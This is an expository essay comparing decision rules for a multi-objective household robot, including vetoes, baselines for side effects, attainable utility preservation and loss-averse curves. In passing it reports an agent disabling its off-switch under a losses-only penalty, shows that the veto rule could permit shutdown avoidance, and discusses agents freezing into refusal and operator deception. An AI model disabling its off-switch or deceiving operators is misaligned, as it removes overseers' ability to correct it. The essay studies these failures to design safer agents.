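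The rule also offers some protection over time, because vectors without negative entries add up to a vector without negative entries. If the effects of the robot's actions add up and its forecasts are right, taking only permitted actions never leaves an objective lower than waiting would have. A robot that maximises a total may reduce privacy a little every day, as long as the gain in cleanliness outweighs the loss.

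### Why this is not the Pareto front

Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. If we apply this definition to objectives instead of people, every action that passes the non-negativity rule either is a Pareto improvement on the default or matches it on every objective. The Pareto front, by contrast, depends on how the available options compare with one another.

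| Option | Value (task, safety, privacy) | No loss relative to waiting | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (0, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
| A | (10, −1, 2) | No | Yes |
| B | (4, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| C | (3, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
| D | (6, 3, −5) | No | Yes |
| E | (1, 2, 1) | Yes | Yes |

The robot refuses D although nothing dominates it, and may choose C although B dominates it. Only B and E pass both tests.

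Any finite set of options that includes the default contains at least one that passes both tests. If an option passes the non-negativity rule, any option that dominates it also passes, because the dominating option is at least as good on every objective. The robot can therefore drop C in favour of B without risking a veto.

### Choosing among the permitted options

The non-negativity rule permits Wait, B, C and E, but the robot still has to choose among them, and the rule alone would let it wait all day. If it picks the option with the highest total, it clears the stairs (B), which scores 5 points to E's 4. If it picks the option whose lowest score is highest, it locks the medicine cabinet and draws the blinds (E), which gains at least one point on every objective, while B gains nothing on privacy. Using the total brings back exchange rates, but only between gains of different sizes, because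 no permitted option is worse than waiting on any objective.

Economists have used almost the same procedure to model how people choose. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, describe a person who already has something, such as a job, and judges the alternatives by several criteria. The person discards every alternative that is worse than the current job on any criterion, chooses the one with the highest total from the rest, and keeps the job if nothing remains. Someone without a job chooses the alternative with the highest total. With the robot's figures, this procedure selects A if there is no default and B if the default is waiting.

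Masatlioglu and Ok proved that, for a finite set of alternatives, a person's choices fit this procedure if and only if they meet three conditions. First, with the status quo fixed, removing options the person would not have chosen must not change the choice. Second, if the person would leave the status quo for some option, they must choose only that option when it is itself the status quo. Third, a status quo that never wins outright against any of the alternatives must not influence the choice.

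The condition about options the person already has makes the agent stick to its choices. Suppose the robot has started on the stairs (B), which now count as its default. Relative to B, mopping (A) is worth (6, −2, 2) and E is worth (−3, 1, 1), so the robot refuses both. A robot with identical values that had started with E would refuse to switch to B, which is worth (3, −1, −1) relative to E. Neither robot can switch its way back to an option it has left, because every switch it accepts raises its total.

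### Bewley's inertia

Masatlioglu and Ok credit related models to Herbert Simon in 1955 and to Truman Bewley, a Yale economist, in 1986. Bewley's theory, later published as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), is the closest precedent for this kind of veto, although it concerns beliefs rather than goals. The theory is named after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

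Bewley represented uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, or priors. A person prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every prior. Many pairs of gambles then have no ranking, so he added an assumption of *inertia*, which says that the person stays with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be anything from 10% to 80%, and can take a bet that pays $15 if the day is dry and costs $10 if it rains. The bet has an expected gain of $12.50 if the chance of rain is 10% and an expected loss of $5 if it is 80%, so this person declines it.

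This is nearly the non-negativity rule, with priors in place of objectives. Bewley also assumed that people choose only plans that no other plan dominates, so his theory has two tests, as with B and E. It does not predict which of the surviving plans a person will choose, and he accepted that some readers would see this as a defect.

The parallel is closer when the rule is stated in terms of weights. An action has no negative entry exactly when its weighted sum is at least zero under every possible set of weights. The robot therefore in effect checks every exchange rate between its goals, just as Bewley's agent checks every prior. Option A fails only when the safety weight exceeds ten times the task weight plus twice the privacy weight. If nobody in the family holds such an extreme view, it is hard to say whom refusing A protects. If the family could agree to exclude such weights, the rule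 would be milder.

In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) separate these two sources of indecision. Someone who is indecisive in beliefs has many priors, as in Bewley's model, while someone who is indecisive in tastes has one prior and many utility functions. The household robot is indecisive in tastes, so when it considers D, it expects both the gain in safety and the loss of privacy to happen. In Bewley's model, at most one prior is right about the rain, so the loss behind a veto may never have been likely. Evidence can also shrink the set of priors to one, and then Bewley's agent takes any bet with a positive expected value. Better evidence about D could correct the −5, but privacy and safety would still be separate goals.

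Bewley's rule also differs in how it treats ties. It requires an alternative to be strictly better under every prior, which rules out little when the priors are beliefs. In his main theorem every prior gives every possible state some probability, so a gamble that pays more in one state and the same in the others is better under all of them. But an action can leave an objective completely unchanged, as clearing the stairs does with privacy. A robot that required a gain on every objective would refuse both B and C, and could only choose between E and waiting. The non-negativity rule therefore allows actions that leave some objectives unchanged.

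Bewley called inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. He granted that a person could just as rationally choose an option that has no ranking against the status quo. *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion* (2009) gives axioms for an agent that leaves its status quo only for an option with higher expected utility under every prior, and finds that having a status quo makes the agent more averse to uncertainty. These theories show that a veto can be coherent, but a designer still needs a reason to want one.

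### Losses that many people would accept

Suppose an agent in the trolley problem can save five people by diverting the trolley towards one, and has separate objectives for lives saved and for not killing anyone by its own act. Diverting the trolley scores (4, −1) relative to doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. Some people think this is the right answer, but the agent would also do nothing at (4,000,000, −1), which far fewer would defend. Because the agent measures every action relative to doing nothing, the five deaths don't count against doing nothing. If the designer had used a single objective that counted deaths, diverting would score 4 and the rule would allow it. Gains can offset losses within an objective but not across objectives, so it matters a good deal how the designer divides them.

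A painful vaccination is a harder case for the rule's supporters, since hardly anyone thinks a moment's pain should outweigh years of protection from disease. If health and comfort are separate objectives, the vaccination counts as a gain in health and a loss in comfort, so a medical robot following the rule would refuse to give it.

The robot may avoid this result if its comfort value covers the whole future, because illness is uncomfortable too. Suppose the needle reduces comfort by one point today and prevents an expected loss of three points in a year's time. Without discounting, comfort rises by two points overall and the rule allows the vaccination. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the three points count for only about 0.08 today, and the rule forbids it. A later gain can thus make up for an earlier loss on the same objective, but the outcome depends on a discount factor that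 the designer may have chosen for other reasons. This does not help with diverting the trolley, because no later event can make up for a loss on the objective of not having killed anyone.

### Two good offers, both refused

Suppose the robot can tidy the study with its camera on, which is worth (5, −1) on task and privacy. Afterwards it can put off some housework to shred old letters, which is worth (−1, 5). It refuses both actions because each would lower one objective, although doing both would gain it (4, 4).

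Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, makes the same kind of case with bets. He follows a bet like the one on rain with its mirror image, which pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But if someone's probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range, so a cautious person could turn down both. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person who cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming and won't change their opinion in between must accept at least one. He concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities. If the argument carries over to goals, the robot needs exact exchange rates between them, and giving each goal a veto is a mistake.

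Bradley and Steele (2014) replied in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In a correction to his paper, Elga later made a concession about one rule, which is to judge an option by its lowest expected value over all the priors. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead foresees that after accepting the first bet they would accept the second, because the pair guarantees $5 while the first alone might lose. They also foresee that after rejecting the first they would reject the second and end with nothing. So they accept both.

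The household robot can do the same if it applies the non-negativity rule to whole plans, since accepting both offers is worth (4, 4) and passes. But it must keep the same zero point throughout. If the robot tidies the study and then treats the result as its new default, shredding the letters still counts as (−1, 5), so the robot refuses. The family is left with (5, −1), which the rule was meant to prevent.

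Planning helps only if the robot knows which requests are coming. If it doesn't know that it will be asked to shred letters, it does well to refuse to tidy the study, because the family might suffer the privacy loss with nothing to offset it. By the time the request to shred letters arrives, the chance to tidy the study may have gone, and refusing again is consistent. The family has missed a gain, but the robot made no error given what it knew.

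Bewley found a related problem: people who expect new opportunities to arise may be unable to follow an undominated plan while also using each opportunity only if it brings a clear improvement. He proved that they can do both if, among other conditions, the uncertainties behind different opportunities are independent. Two bets on the same day's rain don't meet this condition. For goals, the corresponding condition is that the offers affect different objectives. If one offer affects only the task and safety and another affects only privacy, the pair passes exactly when each offer passes, so the robot loses nothing by judging them separately.

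Judging plans as a whole lets unrelated gains offset almost any loss, if the plan is long enough. Suppose the robot sends its video to an outside server (D) today and draws the blinds (E) on each of the next five evenings. If the effects add up, this plan is worth (11, 13, 0) and passes, although the robot could have drawn the blinds without sending the video. One remedy is to compare a plan with every part of it that would pass alone. Drawing the blinds five times is worth (5, 10, 5), and adding D lowers privacy by five points, so the robot drops D. The study and the letters still pass this check because neither passes without the other.

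### As the list of objectives grows

Suppose that a randomly chosen action is as likely to help an objective as to hurt it, that the effects on different objectives are independent, and that no effect is exactly zero. With n objectives, the chance that an action hurts none of them is 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 8 for three objectives, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty. A robot that checked 1,000 random actions would have about a 62% chance of finding at least one permitted action with ten objectives, and about a 0.1% chance with twenty.

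Real objectives are rarely independent. A clumsy action may damage the floor and the furniture and upset the family, while a careful one may be good for all three. This correlation makes an action more likely to pass. In a simple model, each action has ten separate benefits, one for each objective, and a single harm that counts against all ten. The eleven numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the effect on each objective is its benefit minus the harm. Each objective is still as likely to gain as to lose, and the correlation between any two effects is one half. An action passes when the harm is the smallest of the eleven numbers, which happens 1 time in 11.

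Correlation can also rule out more actions. If everything that helps one objective hurts another, no action that affects either will pass, however many the robot considers.

Effects of zero probably let more actions pass than correlation between objectives does, because most household actions don't affect most objectives. If each of ten objectives has an 80% chance of being unaffected, a 10% chance of a gain and a 10% chance of a loss, about 35% of actions pass. But a trained robot would rarely estimate an effect at exactly zero. If its errors are independent and are negative as often as positive, an action that actually affects none of the ten objectives passes only 1 time in 1,024.

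A small tolerance would deal with this. In one version of their model, Masatlioglu and Ok let the person accept a loss of up to a set amount on each good. A tolerance of zero gives the full veto, and as the tolerances grow, the person eventually becomes an ordinary maximiser. Byrnes worried about the same threshold in his essay because he didn't know how to set it. At one extreme the AGI can do nothing, and at the other it misses important conflicts.

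### When every option is bad

Smith and colleagues list *decision paralysis* among the open questions for their approach. An agent with enough objectives and sufficiently cautious settings might never act. They suggest that this could be "a feature rather than a bug", since it seems sensible to ask a person when the agent can't approve of any action.

If the robot compares each option with waiting, then waiting always satisfies the rule, but it may be a terrible choice. Suppose there is smoke in the kitchen and nobody is home. Calling the fire brigade with live video reduces privacy, and breaking a window to let the smoke out reduces safety. Every option except waiting breaks the rule, and the house may burn down. Gerasimou (2015) distinguishes between deferring a choice and sticking with the status quo. The robot can't defer this choice, because the fire may destroy the kitchen while it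 thinks.

A reader raised this problem in the comments on Byrnes's essay, which had made "do nothing" the fallback. The reader proposed that the agent instead keep its options open while it gathered information, worked out a strategy and talked to the other agents concerned, unless that was objectionable too. The reader conceded that people might not yet trust an AGI to do this, and that an AGI determined to preserve its options might do much more harm than one that did nothing, but said there might still be cases where every option was bad and doing nothing was clearly the worst.

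Byrnes replied that lack of trust was his main concern. He was somewhat hopeful that engineers could give an AGI an immediate negative reaction to the thought of deceiving its operator, but the AGI would also have many other motivations, some of which would conflict with that reaction. He thought that giving every such reaction a veto, if that is possible, would be easier than ensuring that the other motivations could never outweigh it. A designer who relies on a weighted sum must choose a weight on honesty large enough to outweigh every gain the agent might imagine, whereas a veto applies regardless of the size of the gain. The agent must still recognise that a plan is deceptive, because a veto can't act on a loss that the value function fails to predict.

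Asking a person is a compromise between freezing and acting alone, but a question interrupts someone, so a robot with an objective against disturbing people would refuse to ask. The designer has to allow for this, for example by exempting questions from the veto. The robot would still compare its options with waiting, but it would ask when every option except waiting was vetoed. If people had to answer every time the robot found nothing useful to do, they might begin to approve its plans without reading them.

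Byrnes's essay describes a more elaborate way of asking. When the AGI detects a conflict, it pauses. Engineers suppress one side and use interpretability tools, which reveal what a system is computing, to see what thought results. They then rewind and do the same with the other side. They choose the thought they prefer and strongly update the AGI's reward predictions to favor it. With a value vector, the engineers could skip the suppression, because the conflict is already visible in the numbers. It would also be better to store their decision separately from the predictions. If they approved D and raised its privacy value from −5 to 0, the robot would no longer refuse, but its forecast would be false and would mislead it when it next had to protect the family's privacy.

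Byrnes intends the veto for the period before people trust the agent. He agreed with the reader that to "freeze in place paralyzed forever" is a bad strategy for humans and would eventually be a bad one for AGIs too. He did not propose a test for when that time has come.

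## Choosing the zero point, the scale and the list of objectives

Before the robot learns anything, its designer has to choose the zero point and scale of each objective and decide which objectives to include. Changing the scale doesn't affect vetoes, but moving the zero point can reverse one, and an objective left off the list can't veto anything.

### Moving zero

So far the robot has compared its options with waiting. Suppose the manufacturer instead compares them with a human operator steering the robot by remote control. The operator gets no more housework done than waiting would, and he tends to leave the mop bucket on the stairs, so his values relative to waiting are (0, −2, 0). Subtracting them raises every option's safety value by two points. Mopping (A) becomes (10, 1, 2) and passes, even though it leaves the floor just as wet.

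The table also includes the state of the house this morning as a baseline. Someone has since unlocked the medicine cabinet, which lowered the safety score by two points.

| Option | Relative to waiting | Relative to the operator | Relative to this morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (0, 0, 0), passes | (0, 2, 0), passes | (0, −2, 0) |
| A | (10, −1, 2) | (10, 1, 2), passes | (10, −3, 2) |
| B | (4, 1, 0), passes | (4, 3, 0), passes | (4, −1, 0) |
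| C | (3, 0, 0), passes | (3, 2, 0), passes | (3, −2, 0) |
| D | (6, 3, −5) | (6, 5, −5) | (6, 1, −5) |
| E | (1, 2, 1), passes | (1, 4, 1), passes | (1, 0, 1), passes |

Lowering the baseline on any objective can only add options to the permitted set, and raising it can only remove them. A manufacturer who wants the robot to mop therefore doesn't need to retrain it and can instead use a careless enough operator as the baseline. If the baseline were a very good operator, worth (5, 1, 0) relative to waiting, all six options would fail, including waiting. At least one option is guaranteed to pass only when the baseline is itself one of the robot's options.

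### Three baselines from work on side effects

Side effects are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. Researchers who study them usually subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead of using a veto. The penalty grows with the distance between the actual state and a baseline state, so these researchers have had to compare baselines closely.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. The agent earned its reward by reaching a goal square and didn't need to touch the belt. With two of the three penalties they tested, it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because an eaten dish differs from the starting state. The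 household robot would interfere in the same way if its baseline were the state of the house this morning. Only E passes, so the robot would lock the medicine cabinet even if a parent had just opened it to fetch a plaster.

An agent can instead compare the world with one in which it never acted. It then has no reason to stop the customer from eating, since he would have eaten anyway. But Krakovna and colleagues found a different fault when they rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase before it reached the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. With most of the penalties they tried, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

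Under a veto, the same baseline lets the robot use past gains to offset later losses. Once it has cleared the stairs, it is a point ahead on safety, so it may then mop and leave the floor wet. If the effects are additive, B followed by A is worth (14, 0, 2) relative to a day of waiting. A fixed zero point also allowed the robot to accept tidying the study and shredding the letters as a pair, so a designer can't keep that benefit without also letting the robot offset new losses with past gains.

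*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *stepwise inaction*, a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The penalty then applies to each change only once, so it gives the agent no reason to put the vase back. The household robot uses this baseline when it compares every option with waiting now.

Stepwise inaction works badly where doing nothing is dangerous. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A veto that used the same baseline would also allow almost any action, because almost anything is better than a crash.

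*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a subtler failure. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent forecasts what will happen if it opens the door and then does nothing, so it is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and walks off. A veto based on the same forecast would never let the agent leave the house. If the forecast instead assumed that the agent would close the door, the veto would let it leave but would not then require it to close the door.

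Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that none of these baselines is satisfactory, because an agent should undo some of its effects, such as the open door, and leave others alone, such as the rescued vase. They also want the baseline to be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues argue instead, in their 2020 paper, that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to separate the outcomes an agent causes from those it doesn't.

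In the kitchen smoke example, a veto blocks calling the fire brigade with live video if the zero point is waiting. If the zero point is instead a competent response to a fire, which would include that call, the veto allows the call and blocks waiting on safety grounds. A competent baseline therefore prevents the paralysis, but someone has to write one for every emergency. Lindner and colleagues note that designing such a policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. Where one can be designed, the robot could simply follow it.

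### What each rule is sensitive to

Changing the zero points or units affects some rules more than others. In the table, "no change" means the rule always selects or permits the same options as before.

| Rule | Add a constant to one objective for every option | Multiply one objective by a positive constant | Apply any increasing function to one objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | No change | No change | No change |
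| Non-negativity rule | Can change | No change | No change if zero stays at zero |
| Weighted sum | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Maximin | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Suppose the designer cubes every safety figure. The order of the figures stays the same, so A, B, D and E are still the undominated options. Zero also stays at zero, so the veto still rules out A and D. But a robot that adds up the figures now prefers D, at 28, to A, at 11. If the designer instead moves zero by taking the operator as the baseline, every total rises by two and A still has the highest, but the veto on A disappears.

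Maximin, which looks only at the lowest value, depends on both the zero point and the scale. It picks E when values are measured from waiting. When they are measured from the operator, A and E tie with a lowest value of 1, and changing the unit of safety breaks the tie. A becomes (10, 2, 2) and wins if the designer counts safety in half-points, but it becomes (10, 0.5, 2) and loses if one point of safety covers twice as much. Maximin's choice is unaffected only by changes that treat all objectives alike, such as doubling every figure.

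Calibration is therefore a different task for each rule. The Pareto front needs none, but it leaves four options to choose from. For a weighted sum, the designer has to ask how much privacy the family would give up for a clean floor, and must settle d − 1 such ratios for d objectives. The position of zero doesn't matter. For a veto, the designer sets the zero points by asking what would count as a loss of privacy and what would count as a loss of safety. Different people can answer these questions separately, without comparing a wet floor with a video. For maximin, the designer must set both the zero points and the ratios, because a point below zero has to be equally serious on every objective.

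Smith and colleagues list calibration and the choice of a zero point among the open problems of multi-objective learning. They call setting a relative scale "unavoidable" and ask whether an agent could learn it. It is unavoidable for the rules they study, which add up transformed values, and they have begun to test how well such rules work when the reward structure changes. A veto needs a relative scale only if the designer adds a tolerance, because a tolerance of half a point is meaningless until someone defines the size of a point.

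Learning errors also affect some of these rules more than others. If the robot's privacy estimates are all a point too high, a sum and a veto measured from waiting are unaffected, because the robot overrates every option equally, including waiting, and the error cancels. If the veto instead uses an outside baseline, such as the operator's record, the error doesn't cancel, and the robot will approve some actions that reduce privacy. This is a practical reason to measure from an option the robot can evaluate.

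### Goals that nobody listed

Clearing the stairs is worth (4, 1, 0) even if one of the toys is a castle that a child has spent a week building. The family cares about the castle, but the list of objectives contains only the task, safety and privacy, so these values don't include its loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under some conditions, leaving anything a person cares about out of a robot's objective eventually lowers that person's utility. In their model, the person's utility U rises continuously with each of L attributes of the world. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises continuously with every attribute, like the total cost of a basket of goods. No attribute i can fall below its floor, bᵢ. The robot increases a continuous proxy, which rises with only J < L of the attributes, until the proxy is as high as it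 can get.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its floor. If an unlisted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could increase the proxy by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

The floor might be harmless, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when ending there is bad. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, the robot leaves the person with utility of at most u if the floor of some unlisted attribute is low enough. They also proved that this guarantee fails without the condition. The condition typically holds because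 of diminishing returns, where each further unit of a listed attribute adds less utility or takes more resources.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A site that scores 5 on each attribute has a utility of 20, the highest possible. Suppose the designers list only revenue and engagement as objectives, and the other two attributes can fall to zero. A site that maximises the sum of the two listed attributes then scores about 7.1 on each and has a utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulations, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes were listed.

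A veto on the listed attributes doesn't prevent this. The step in the first proof raises one listed attribute and lowers only an unlisted one, so the non-negativity rule permits it. The veto even concentrates the damage on unlisted attributes, because once the robot has used up all slack, it can improve a listed attribute only by lowering another attribute, and the veto protects all the listed ones.

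The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to a household robot. It assumes that a single constraint ties all the attributes together, so the robot can always gain by draining the unlisted ones, but loading the dishwasher takes nothing from the castle. The theorem also concerns a robot that optimises without limit, whereas the website improved before it got worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accordingly groups the result with work on limiting optimisation to reduce the risks of misspecified objectives.

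Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every unlisted attribute constant and its proxy matches the person's utility for the listed ones. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the person's utility. They also consider a person who regularly revises the list, which helps if the robot moves slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. But they say that getting a robot to leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged is a fundamentally difficult problem.

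### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Conservative Agency*, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward, which don't have to include anything the designer cares about. The agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. It compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

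Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a share of the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the result doesn't depend on the common unit of the auxiliary rewards. The individual terms resemble the household robot's values relative to waiting. However, the robot's value vector predicts how one policy will do on every objective, while each auxiliary value describes how well the agent could still do on one auxiliary reward if it switched to pursuing that reward. The best policy may be different for each auxiliary reward.

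Random auxiliary goals can stand in for unlisted ones because major damage interferes with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every goal that involves the vase. Suppose an agent can reach nine states, and a random goal assigns each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The best state is worth 0.9 on average. If an irreversible action leaves only four states reachable, the best of those is worth 0.8 on average. The action removes the best state for an average of five in nine random goals, so even a small sample of goals is likely to include one that the action harms. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five random goals were enough.

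Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each testing for one unwanted behavior: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An agent with no penalty did the first three. The full version of AUP, which planned ahead with a perfect model, avoided all five. They then changed one design choice at a time. The version that measured change from the starting state blocked the pallet, and the version that measured it from what would have happened if the agent had never acted put the vase back.

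An agent using a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch. Avoiding shutdown can help an agent achieve more on almost every auxiliary goal, so the penalty did not discourage it. AUP therefore penalises gains as well. Like the losses-only version, the non-negativity rule ignores gains. If waiting leads to shutdown and a shut-down robot does no housework, disabling the switch is a gain on the task and may cause no loss on safety or privacy. The rule then permits it, unless the designer lists staying correctable as an objective. But penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018.

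*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent had one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while exploring at random. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. On four tasks, AUP caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty. It earned more reward than that agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP on two tasks, but also to less reward. When λ was large enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

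The method does not determine the right λ, so *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts a similar weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues doubt that any λ works where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. In such settings, every action leads to a very different outcome from inaction, so a penalty weak enough to let the agent act may be too weak to prevent real damage.

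AUP also protects only what affects the agent's own abilities. It is likely to penalize crushing the castle, because the robot can then no longer reach any state in which the castle stands. But it probably won't penalize sending video to an outside server (D), because the robot can still do almost everything it could do before. A designer who knows that the family values privacy should still list it as an objective.

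The AUP penalty can be added, with a minus sign, as a fourth objective alongside the three listed ones, but it needs a tolerance. Without one, a strict veto would stop the robot altogether, because nearly every action changes some auxiliary value a little and would therefore count as a loss. The designer again has to decide how much change is too much.

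## Rules between a veto and a sum

A strict veto stops the household robot from mopping over the loss of a single point of safety, while a plain sum lets it mop, counting that point the same as any other. Designers have proposed several intermediate rules that weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain but don't always forbid it. When researchers tried some of these rules on learning agents in small simulated worlds, the choice of rule affected both how quickly the agents learned and what they finally did.

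### From the minimum to the maximum

Byrnes's essay on conservatism orders the ways of combining predictions about the parts of a plan. They range from the cautious minimum through the mean to the maximum, under which one attractive part is enough to make the whole plan attractive. The ways of combining objectives can be ordered the same way.

The maximin rule ranks options by their lowest value. Of the six options, it selects E, whose lowest value is 1, while ranking by the mean or the maximum selects A. The veto (the non-negativity rule) allows an option exactly when its lowest value is at least zero, so a maximin robot that is free to wait never chooses an option that the veto forbids.

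A designer can move along the line by changing one parameter. Skalse and Abate give a smooth version of the maximum:

S(v) = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(αvᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(αvᵢ)

This is an average in which the weight on each value depends on the value itself. A large positive α gives nearly the maximum, α = 0 gives the mean, and a large negative α gives nearly the minimum. The robot picks A at α = 0 and E at α = −1.

At the cautious end, the formula can lower an outcome's score when one of its values rises. With α = −1, it scores (0, 5) at about 0.033 and (0, 10) at about 0.0005, because the 10 gets so little weight that it barely affects the average. An agent using the formula could therefore turn down five more points on one objective even when it would lose nothing on the other. Summing transformed values avoids this, as long as the transformation is strictly increasing.

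### Thresholds in order of importance

*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* looks at one objective at a time. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold τᵢ for each one except the last. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the comparison of two value vectors in a way that amounts to three steps:

1. Replace every value except the last with min(vᵢ, τᵢ), so that anything above the threshold counts as just reaching it.
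2. Compare the vectors on the most important objective. The higher one wins.
3. If they tie, go on to the next objective, and compare the last one without a cap.

If the robot first requires a safety value of at least zero and then maximizes task value, it rules out only A. It picks D, which has the highest task value of the rest, and goes through every room sending video to an outside server. It ignores the 5-point privacy loss because privacy isn't in the ordering. If the designer adds privacy, also with a threshold of zero, the robot picks B.

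If every objective except the task has a threshold of zero and waiting is an option, the rule always makes the same choice as vetoing the actions that miss a threshold and then picking the one with the highest task value. Waiting meets every threshold, so the chosen action must meet them too, and it must do at least as well as waiting on the task.

The veto and the threshold rule differ when no option reaches every threshold. Suppose there is smoke in the kitchen, and the designer scores safety and privacy, in that order, relative to an ordinary day. Waiting scores (−8, 0), and calling the fire brigade with live video scores (−1, −2). A veto rejects both options. The threshold rule depends on the order of importance, which hardly matters on an ordinary day. Here it makes the call if safety comes first and waits, at the risk of losing the house, if privacy comes first.

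Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, describe setting thresholds on all objectives as maximin in discrete steps. Bringing every objective up to its threshold takes priority over raising one that is already high, but beyond the thresholds the rule no longer favours the lowest objective. They wanted a continuous compromise, partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance. They also doubted that people value something highly up to a fixed level and not at all beyond it.

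### Curves that magnify losses

A *soft maximin* rule of the kind they propose passes each value through a curve f and adds up the results. The curve always rises, but it gets flatter as values increase, so losses weigh more than gains. The starting point was a curve by Rolf called MORE (multi-objective reward exponential):

MORE: f(x) = −exp(−x)

Smith and colleagues shifted it up by one so that a value of zero stays at zero, and called the result exponential loss aversion:

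ELA: f(x) = 1 − exp(−x)

Under ELA, no gain is ever worth more than 1. They therefore tried two curves that keep rising. Linear-exponential loss aversion adds a straight line, and split-function exp-log loss aversion uses a logarithm for gains:

LELA: f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) + x

SFELLA: f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

For option A, SFELLA gives ln 11 for the task, 1 − e for safety and ln 3 for privacy, which is 2.40 − 1.72 + 1.10 = 1.78. The scores for all six options are:

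| Option | Value (task, safety, privacy) | Sum | LELA | ELA | SFELLA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (10, −1, 2) | 11 | 11.15 | 0.15 | 1.78 |
| B | (4, 1, 0) | 5 | 6.61 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| C | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3.95 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| D | (6, 3, −5) | 4 | −141.47 | −145.47 | −144.08 |
| E | (1, 2, 1) | 4 | 6.13 | 2.13 | 2.48 |

Every option scores exactly 3 lower under MORE than under ELA, so the two rank the options in the same order. D scores far too low to be chosen under any of the curves, since a loss of 5 points lowers its score by about 147. The result for A, which loses only one point, depends on the curve.

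SFELLA ranks E above B even though neither option has any losses. The logarithm makes each further point on an objective worth less than the one before, so E's four points, spread over three objectives, score higher than B's five, most of which are for the task. A designer who uses SFELLA only for caution therefore also gets a rule that favours evenly spread gains. A veto followed by a sum provides caution without favouring evenness, and it picks B.

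If the robot can choose only among Wait, A and C, it chooses A under SFELLA, by 1.78 to 1.39, and leaves the floor wet, whereas under the veto it chooses C.

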